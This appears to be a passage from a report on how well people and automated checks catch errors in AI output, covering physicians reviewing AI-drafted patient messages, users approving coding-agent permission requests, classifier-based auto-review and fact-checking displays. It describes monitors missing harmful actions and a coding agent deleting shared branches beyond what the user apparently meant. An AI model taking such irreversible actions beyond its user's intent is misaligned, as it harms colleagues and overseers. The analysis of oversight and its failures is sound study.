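| GPT-family model, scores the whole note | 58.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 1.80 | −0.09 |
| Gemini-family model, same prompt | 90.9% | 19.9% | 2.1% | 3.37 | 1.19 |
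| Several steps: list the facts, then check each | – | 24.6% | 2.7% | – | 1.24 |
| One prompt: list the facts, then check each | – | 36.9% | 6.2% | – | 1.20 |

The GPT-family judge could not tell notes with omissions from sound ones, although it was prompted to look for missing information. The Gemini-family model did much better on both kinds of error, but the gap between the two kinds remained. Reasoning, which the researchers could not switch off for that model, may partly explain its better results.

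Telling an AI judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions. When a GPT-family judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the transcript supported the note, it flagged 9.6% of notes with omissions and 8.9% of sound ones. When the researchers also asked it whether anything important was missing, the rates rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. The judge caught four times as many omissions, but its ability to tell the two kinds of note apart (d') rose only from 0.04 to 0.23.

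Changing the task did raise sensitivity. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one appears in the note, so it looks for specific facts instead of searching for whatever is missing. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method and describe a trade-off in which one catches more omissions and the other raises fewer false alarms. Their d' values are almost the same, so the versions differ mainly in criterion. These estimates are rough because the false-alarm rates come from 112 sound notes and the researchers set the rules for flagging after seeing the results. Neither version handled cases where the note left out the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere.

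A physician could use the same method by reading the patient's message and deciding what the reply must include before opening the draft. I expect this would help most with errors like the missed ketoacidosis, but Biro and colleagues did not test it.

Fox and colleagues suggest that human reviewers don't share the machines' particular weakness for omissions, while accepting that the comparison with Biro's physicians is only indicative. The other human figures that they collected do not settle the matter:

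- Two physicians who judged whether clinical texts contained a false statement were right 81% and 69% of the time.
- Twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. These omissions were detectable from the text itself, so they were easier than a missing diagnosis.
- Clinicians who had the source document beside an AI summary found 50.4% of omissions.

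None of these studies tested the same people on both incorrect statements and omissions. The physicians in Biro's study caught about as large a share of omissions as the two fact-listing methods did, but on a different task and with an unknown rate of false alarms. People may therefore be about equally poor at finding both kinds of error, and these figures give no reason to think they are good at finding omissions. If so, an AI check would be most useful for what a draft says, and physicians would do better to look for what it leaves out.

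The 50.4% comes from *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that highlights source passages that seem important but are missing from the summary. In 75 reviews by three clinicians, the tool raised the share of omissions covered to 79.0% without making the reviews take longer, but that figure includes omissions that the tool highlighted and the clinician didn't report. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The highlights also weren't very selective on long hospital records and research articles, where the tool had to highlight 62 to 72% of the source sentences to keep the risk of missed omissions below the researchers' chosen limit. Experiments with fact-checkers, covered later, test other ways of showing people the source evidence.

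### Noticing an error and correcting it

Biro and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the physician corrected it. If a physician noticed the misspelt medication name but left it because the patient would understand it, they counted the error as missed. The share of errors that physicians failed to notice may therefore be lower than two-thirds.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured the two steps separately, though with teaching videos instead of medical messages. Twelve experts rated 12 videos on ten aspects of teaching quality, using a five-point scale. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each aspect, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

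The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. This gives a d' of about 1.1, meaning they had some ability to tell correct scores from incorrect ones, and a criterion of about 0.7, meaning they needed fairly strong evidence before objecting. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They caught undeserved praise somewhat more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

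The experts rated each video before seeing the AI's score. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. But the low revision rate after planted errors doesn't show that experts failed to correct them, because an expert who gave a video 4, saw a planted 2 and disagreed with it was right to stay at 4.

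How often experts moved their ratings towards a planted error would be more informative, but the paper reports this ambiguously. It gives the figure as 17% of revised ratings, which would be about 11 of the 312 ratings involved and would mean that experts were hard to mislead. However, it compares that figure with a percentage of all ratings. If the 17% is also a percentage of all ratings, the number is about 53, and most revisions after a planted error went the wrong way.

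In the video study, an expert who saw a bad score and did nothing kept their own judgment, but a physician who saw a bad draft and did nothing sent the AI's text to the patient. The physician's doubts therefore protect the patient only if the physician acts on them. A portal could borrow from the video study by asking physicians, before they see the draft, whether the patient's message needs urgent attention. Both the physician and the software could then detect a mismatch between that answer and the draft. This would take extra time and would not help catch misspelt medication names.

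Correcting a draft can also introduce new errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly and revised others by giving the AI instructions. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but was less precise and introduced errors, so a doctor who tells the AI to fix a fault still has to check the new draft.

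### From a simulated inbox to a real one

Biro and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate, so we cannot calculate the physicians' sensitivity (d') from their hit rate of about one in three. The physicians' d' would be about 1.2 if they had needlessly corrected 5% of the sound drafts, but zero if they had needlessly corrected a third of them.

False alarms in this task would be hard to measure even in a larger study. Physicians edit sound drafts for many reasons, such as tone, length or the way their clinic works, so an edit does not mean they thought the draft was wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that adapting generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations was one of the main kinds of editing. Researchers would need to ask physicians whether they thought the draft contained an error.

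It is also unclear how much harm the drafts did, because no physicians in the simulation answered the same messages without them. Some might have mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach virus even without a draft. Medical Economics lists automation bias, confirmation bias and heavy workloads among the possible causes of the misses, but the study cannot separate these from ordinary diagnostic error.

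Dangerous drafts are probably rarer in a real inbox than in Biro and colleagues' simulation, where they made up four of the 18 drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated study of cancer care in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Biro and colleagues suspect that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, physicians could miss a larger share of the dangerous drafts in a real inbox, since people tend to detect a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer.

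In real clinics, however, clinicians discard most drafts. In the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of drafts. In one of these trials, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing, whereas 35 to 45% of physicians in the simulation sent each faulty draft untouched. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) similarly reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts. The system there also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which made up 80% of the total. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise finds that clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

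Some evidence suggests that clinicians discard drafts selectively. *Retrieval‑Augmented Guardrails for AI‑Drafted Patient‑Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in those that they discarded. Obvious errors were less common in the used drafts, but subtle ones, such as failing to escalate an urgent problem, were slightly more common. We would expect this if clinicians reject drafts that look wrong and overlook what is missing. But it doesn't prove that they noticed the errors, because complicated patient messages may lead to worse drafts and also be ones that clinicians prefer to answer themselves.

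Drafts have not clearly saved time either. In one trial in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians spent as long as before reading and replying, although they reported less exhaustion. In another, physicians spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. They may have spent the extra reading time checking the drafts, or they may just have had more text to read.

Researchers at Dartmouth estimated how much editing such drafts would need (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*). They had language models answer real past messages and partly synthetic ones, and trained another model to match the content of each draft with a clinician's reply. No clinician edited a draft for a live patient, because the hospital did not use AI in its portal. The best drafts would have reduced editing by an estimated 25 to 26%. With the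 best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 80% of the draft's content did not match the clinician's reply, and 57% of the clinician's reply was missing from the draft.

Much of that mismatch comes from clinicians' differing preferences. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated saving was 24%, slightly less than with the best AI drafts. A low score therefore doesn't mean a draft is wrong, and the amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors a reviewer has found. Physicians who are busy shortening a long draft may also have less attention left for checking it, which could explain why some physicians in Biro's study changed the text but left the error in.

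In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says that editing 75% of a message may take more effort than writing it from scratch. He guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30%. Based on the estimated savings, the best current drafts need much more editing than that, which is consistent with clinicians discarding most of them.

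The finding most relevant to patient safety is that AI drafts can omit questions that clinicians ask. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Without special prompting or training, the smaller models included such questions in only 2% and 5% of drafts, but they included a medical assessment in 89%, compared with 34% for clinicians. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, whereas a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft's advice isn't obviously wrong, so a reviewer who checked only the text of the draft could well have approved it. Seegmiller and colleagues reduced such omissions by training the models on examples built around what clinicians' replies typically contain. After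 training, 29% of drafts included questions about symptoms and 20% included questions about medication.

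## Approving an AI agent's actions when harmful ones are rare

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages. One common safeguard is the permission request, in which the agent shows the user what it is about to do and waits for approval. The user may approve hundreds of actions before a harmful one appears, whereas more than a fifth of the drafts in the doctors' simulated inbox contained a significant error.

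Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical harmful action by its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are leftover parallel versions of a project's code. The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The command was valid and related to the request, so the cues were weak: a vague instruction, a part of the command that pointed to the server, and the fact that the deletion was irreversible. An agent's own explanation adds little independent evidence. Anthropic's automated checker for such actions did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results.

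### How often users approve

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a rate of 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work.

Many users stop answering approval requests one by one as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

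That may be right, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of how many harmful actions users catch. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). An interruption can also come too late if the action is irreversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible among customers who build their own agents on its models.

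By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had also written a rule that approves certain commands without asking them, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Developers have since moved much of the checking to other AI models. Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks each risky action, became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. OpenAI and Cursor offer similar systems for their coding agents.

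### Approval rates and carelessness

Anthropic suggests that a 97% approval rate means many users are clicking through by reflex. The rate alone cannot show this. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful. All three of these users approve 97% of requests:

- One rejects 3% at random and catches 3% of the harmful requests.
- One has a d' of 1.81, like the reviewer in the earlier examples, and catches about 45%.
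- One catches every harmful request and turns down a further 2% for reasons of taste.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is also inconclusive. Users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, but they rarely have much reason to refuse a request to run a test or install a listed package.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

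This is a very low hit rate, but Anthropic, like the doctors' study, gives no false-alarm rate. If the testers also rejected 3% of harmless requests, their d' was about 0.8 and they were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected only 0.2%, their d' was about 1.8 and the problem was an extremely high criterion. The setting could also have raised the criterion, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, had no files of their own to lose, and so had less reason to be careful than a developer on a real project. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support the change of default.

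### The cost calculation at 1% prevalence

The table applies the threshold rule from the first section to 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The reviewer has a d' of 1.81 throughout.

| A miss costs | Best criterion (c) | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests rejected, of 9,900 | Share of requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same as a false alarm | 2.54 | 5 | 3 | 99.9% |
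| 9 times a false alarm | 1.32 | 34 | 127 | 98.4% |
| 30 times a false alarm | 0.66 | 60 | 582 | 93.6% |
| 99 times a false alarm | 0 | 82 | 1,809 | 81.1% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy is right 99.02% of the time, barely more often than approving everything unread, and catches only about 5% of the harmful requests. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion favors neither approval nor rejection, and the reviewer catches about 82% of the harmful requests but also rejects 18% of the harmless ones. Fewer than one in 20 of the rejected requests is harmful.

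For this reviewer, an approval rate of 97% would be right if a miss were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems too low for many harmful actions. If turning down a harmless request takes 30 seconds of the user's time, a harmful action that takes 50 minutes to fix is about 100 times as bad. Deleting a production database could easily be thousands of times as bad.

However, this calculation leaves out the time spent checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, includes it in a model of a worker who wants to minimise total time, including the time lost to errors that get through. If κ is the average time needed to find a flaw that is there, R the cost of fixing a flaw once found and C the cost of missing it, checking pays only when the share of flawed outputs exceeds

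κ / (C − R)

Suppose a user needs 30 seconds on average to see what is wrong with a harmful command, rejecting it takes another 30 seconds, and approving it loses the user 50 minutes. The threshold prevalence above which checking saves time is then 0.5/49.5, or about 1%. At 1% prevalence, this user would lose no time on average by approving everything unread. If the harm takes 50 hours to repair, the threshold falls to about one in 6,000 and the user should certainly check. A user who bears only part of the harm, because the deleted branches belong to colleagues, will stop checking sooner than everyone else would want.

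Users seldom know how common harmful requests are. A run of requests without visible trouble can make harmful ones seem rarer than they are, especially if the damage is discovered later or affects someone else. According to Lijo, it takes about 300 outputs, all properly checked and found sound, to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, so requests approved without being read don't count.

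### Why people miss rare targets

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known experiment on it, published in 2005 as *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had participants look for tools in images made to resemble X-rayed baggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

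A person following the cost rule would also miss more tools when tools are rare. If the observers who missed 7% had a neutral criterion, their d' was about 3. At 1% prevalence, a person with that d' who maximized accuracy would miss 53% of the tools. The participants missed fewer than that, which fits the earlier finding that people adjust their cut-offs too little. The low-prevalence effect becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in security and medicine.

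The effect also appears among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half of the cases were therefore positive. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the separate session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since people in a test session also know they are being watched.

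One kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent can do harm in many ways, so each kind of harmful request may be far rarer than harmful requests as a whole.

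Researchers disagree about how the rarity of a target affects the person searching for it. For example, a user approving a long chain of commands with a dangerous one near the end may stop reading halfway, read the dangerous command but require more evidence before objecting than if such commands were common, or press the approval key before taking anything in.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that changing the prevalence of targets changed people's criterion and the time they took to decide that no target was present, but not their sensitivity (d'). They conclude that rarity affects both the criterion for judging each item and a "quitting threshold", the point at which people give up looking. A shorter search can leave d' unchanged because people who inspect fewer items also have fewer chances to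 mistake a harmless one for a target, so hits and false alarms can fall together.

Eye-tracking research supports the idea that searchers quit early when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that they look directly at fewer objects in these conditions. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects this explanation for displays that change during the search. Some misses also come from the habit of pressing one key, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. A short delay before a command runs, during which the user can cancel it, could help someone who notices the mistake right after pressing the key, but not someone who stopped reading halfway.

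Rarity can make people either more or less reluctant to report a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compares the low-prevalence effect, in which people become more reluctant, with an opposite effect, in which they expand a category to include more borderline cases as clear examples become scarce. Cox examines whether feedback determines which of the two occurs. This could matter for agents because users usually aren't told whether their approvals were correct, though they may take the absence of trouble as a sign that they were.

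### Rarity and time on watch

The low-prevalence effect differs from the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth demonstrated the decrement in 1948 by having people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. Detection fell within the first half hour. Each double step was brief, so anyone whose attention lapsed missed it. In screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. People can miss rare targets even in a short session while fully alert.

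Permission requests resemble screening because the command stays on the screen until the user answers, but they also arrive over hours of other work. Users may therefore miss dangerous commands both because they are rare and because attention declines over time. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The drop may reflect declining attention (a vigilance decrement), but testers had also seen more harmless requests by then and so had more reason to think danger was rare. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the others, for example by working faster.

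The decline may also come from a stricter criterion for rejecting requests, as it usually does with factory inspectors late in a shift. If early testers rejected 3% of harmless requests and late testers rejected 0.5%, d' stayed at about 0.9.

Based on these figures, breaks would probably help testers little, although they are the natural remedy for a vigilance decrement. Even if a break restored every tester to early-session performance, the testers would still miss 83% of the dangerous commands. Breaks also take up the user's time or leave the agent idle.

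### Planted test items and bursts

Research on rare targets comes mostly from visual search, and few studies test AI outputs directly. UK AISI's research agenda says more work is needed on how auditors handle a stream of almost entirely harmless data. Anthropic's experiment used only one dangerous command per person, so it cannot show how detection changes with prevalence. Lijo varied the error rate that reviewers expected, but the reviewers were AI models checking figures in business briefs. When told that errors were one-tenth as common as they really were, the models checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and they missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. It is unknown whether people would react as strongly.

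Most remedies for missed rare targets in visual search have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, including forcing slow responses and having participants search in pairs. The only one that raised detection added bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms, so at least part of the benefit may have come from a lower criterion for reporting a target.

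*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared such a burst with planted targets spread through the task. In the study, 102 students searched for a letter T among 12 similar shapes, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In the altered blocks, the students also saw 50 extra displays with feedback. These came either in a burst, where half contained a T, or scattered through the task, where all did. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

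Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets improved sensitivity (d'), but false alarms were so rare that it is difficult to be sure. In their eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. If the false-alarm rate had risen from 1% to 1.8% at the same time, d' would have stayed the same.

The benefit was also limited to the kind of target planted. When students looked for both a T and an O but the planted targets were all Ts, they got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that they improved by looking first at items that resembled the planted target, not by inspecting more items. A company that planted only file deletions among an agent's requests might therefore teach users to look for deletions while they continued to miss leaked passwords. Another experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets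 seem more common, not through the feedback alone.

Planted items also take time to review. The scattered targets increased the number of displays by a fifth and raised prevalence from 10% to 25%, measured by the number of targets. To raise the share of harmful permission requests from 1% to 10%, a developer would have to add one fake harmful request for every ten real requests. Users who already find the requests tiresome might turn them off.

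Planting fewer items would still be useful for measuring performance. Many airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, tell screeners at once when they have found one, and retrain those whose monthly results fall below a standard. An employer could similarly plant fake harmful commands among an agent's requests, as long as approving one did nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment. The employer should also count rejections of harmless requests, because otherwise it would reward reviewers for rejecting everything.

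Two other approaches change the reviewer's task or incentives. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants picked the item most similar to the target in every display, even when no target was present, and the low-prevalence effect became much smaller. A user could similarly pick the riskiest of an agent's last 20 commands. But someone must then decide whether that command is harmful, and Becker and colleagues report that the effect returned when other researchers added this second decision. Larger rewards for some targets can also help people find rare ones, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*.

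### Second readers

Having two reviewers check each item doubles the labour, and the evidence on whether it reduces the low-prevalence effect is mixed. Even when rarity affects both reviewers equally, the second can catch some of what the first missed. Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25% if their misses were unrelated, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. Together they would also raise more false alarms than one reviewer would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared planted cases with double screening and found that the planted cases gave no better sensitivity.

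A human reviewer adds very little after a good automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected six of these. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Filtering what people see

An automated filter can instead approve most actions and leave a few for the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can change or reach. The other 720 would each have needed the user's approval under the old system. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to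 continue, so only three actions reached the user.

Cursor's system interrupts users more often. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

Anthropic has published error rates for a two-stage classifier, which show how such a filter changes prevalence. A quick check, told to err towards blocking, caught 93.4% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The classifier then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions. After both stages, it caught 83% and wrongly blocked 0.4%. A stricter cut-off on the first check alone would have caught only about 59% at that false-alarm rate, so the careful reasoning apparently adds evidence. The second stage raises sensitivity (d') from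 about 2.9 to 3.6, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only 52 cases.

At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, users who saw everything the quick check flagged would have about 935 requests to judge, and 10% of those would be harmful. If they saw only what both stages flagged, they would have about 123 to judge, and 68% would be harmful. The second arrangement would spare users about 800 decisions but let through 17 harmful actions instead of seven.

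In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Users are better placed than a classifier to say what they meant by "clean up old branches", so it makes sense to ask them about consent, but they can answer only if the filter passes the question on. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and recommends that people still check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

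Evidence from real use is less clear. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how common harm was among all sessions.

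Someone also has to check the filter. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that a fallible AI system's checks need to be verified too, and would rather limit how much material enters review. In the example, the 9,877 requests that pass both stages include 17 harmful ones, or 0.17%. Harmful requests are much rarer in this group than in the original set, which makes the prevalence problem much worse for a person auditing a sample. Planted items would therefore be a more practical way to measure what the filter misses.

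Users would also need to change their own criterion. When two-thirds of the requests that reach them are harmful, the right response to weak evidence is usually to reject. A user who kept approving 97% of requests would reject about four of the 123, and at least 79 of the 83 harmful actions that the filter caught would go ahead.

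## Fact-checkers shown evidence, reasons, verdicts or highlights

When an AI filter passes a case to a person, it often has more to share, such as evidence, reasons, a verdict and an estimate of how likely that verdict is to be right. The designer has to decide how much of this to show the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared several options, using paid raters who checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were true.

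### Sending people the cases the AI is least sure of

The test set consisted of 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The raters in the experiments came from the recruitment site Prolific and had no particular skill in fact-checking. They could search the web before answering.

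The researchers also built an AI checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people. The checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotes, explains what the quotes imply for each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that reached this verdict, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. Verdicts with higher confidence were right more often.

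Confidence-based routing keeps the AI's answer when its confidence is high and sends the rest to people. Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Replacing the AI's verdicts with the raters' therefore gave about 30 more correct verdicts, or 1.6% of the whole set.

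| Who judges | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Single raters, unaided | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters, unaided | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with unaided raters judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The raters helped even though they were much less accurate than the AI overall, because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were difficult for the AI. The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. They report that using a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on choosing 0.62.

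### Ten ways of presenting the AI's work

A second wave of experiments split new and returning raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different selections of the checker's output, ranging from a bare list of search results to the full set of evidence, reasons, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Raters saw on-screen warnings that the AI's material could be misleading.

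On the 280 uncertain sentences, only search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. The paper's chart gives unaided accuracy as 69.3% and its appendix gives 67.3%, but only 67.3% fits the separate results for right and wrong AI verdicts. Those separate results show why the other displays did not help overall. The table's d' and c values are calculated from the percentages. They count any disagreement with the AI's verdict as a rejection, even when the rater could not see it.

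| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Evidence, reasons and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Showing raters evidence improved their ability to tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding reasons and verdicts mostly made raters agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

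Jain and colleagues call the drop from 61.5% over-reliance, which they define as doing significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI is wrong. By that definition, even someone who used the verdicts perfectly could over-rely. If raters' errors were independent of the AI's, shifting their cut-offs by the ideal amount for verdicts that are right 60.5% of the time would have made them right in about 82% of cases when the AI was right and 49% when it was wrong. The actual figures were 86% and 45%, so the raters relied on the AI only a little more than they should have. The sentences had been selected because the AI was unsure, so its verdicts could help very little, and even the ideal strategy would have brought overall accuracy to just 69%.

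Quoted evidence can still help when the AI draws the wrong conclusion, because the search may have found the decisive source anyway. But raters need something to direct them to that source. They took longest with search results that had no selected quotes, and their accuracy was 68.7%, about the same as with no help. Accuracy was lowest, at 64.9%, when raters saw the opposing fact-checks. This was a weak test of debate as a method, because the fact-checks contained twice as much text as the next longest display and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

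The advantage of evidence over no help is less certain than the paper suggests. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would require a value below about 0.006 for significance. The advantage also shrank when the researchers offered raters a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for being at least 80% accurate. Raters offered the bonus scored 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without it, and the difference was not significant. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw reasons and verdicts remained just as inclined to follow them.

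### What practice changed

The 91.3% figure comes from a further experiment with evidence, in which the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues find that 91.3% is significantly higher than the 89.3% from the first wave. However, the evidence experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the first-wave raters were new to the task. No unaided group ran alongside it, so part of the two-point gain could come from practice, as the researchers acknowledge.

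A later wave supports this suspicion. Single raters working unaided were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing with unaided raters reached 90.3%, and showing them evidence raised this only to 90.5%. On the uncertain sentences, evidence made no significant difference to individual raters either. Practised raters may have found the same sources themselves.

The fullest display, with evidence, reasons, verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, although it showed raters that the AI's confidence was low. Ideal use of the verdicts would have raised accuracy to about 75%. Raters should give a verdict of fixed accuracy less weight as they improve, and these raters seem not to have adjusted enough. An organisation that tests a display on new reviewers and then leaves it in place could make its experienced reviewers less accurate.

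Routing also leaves most of the remaining errors in sentences that no person reviews. The AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, so it got about 125 wrong. Even under the best arrangement, which was 91.3% accurate overall, those make up about three-quarters of all remaining errors. Better displays for the 280 sentences that people reviewed cannot fix them.

### Colouring the doubtful parts

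A designer can change how the output itself looks instead of adding a panel of evidence. Highlighting makes part of a text stand out, but whether that helps depends on how well the highlights predict errors.

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a valid highlight can help. Participants chose the better of two cars for a delivery business by comparing their ratios of cargo space to length. In the first experiment, people using an AI search tool were about twice as fast as those using an ordinary search engine, and about as accurate on routine comparisons. On the last comparison, the AI tended to report one large car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

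The figure on the screen was oddly small for such a large car, a cue that it was wrong, but nobody who received it asked the tool again.

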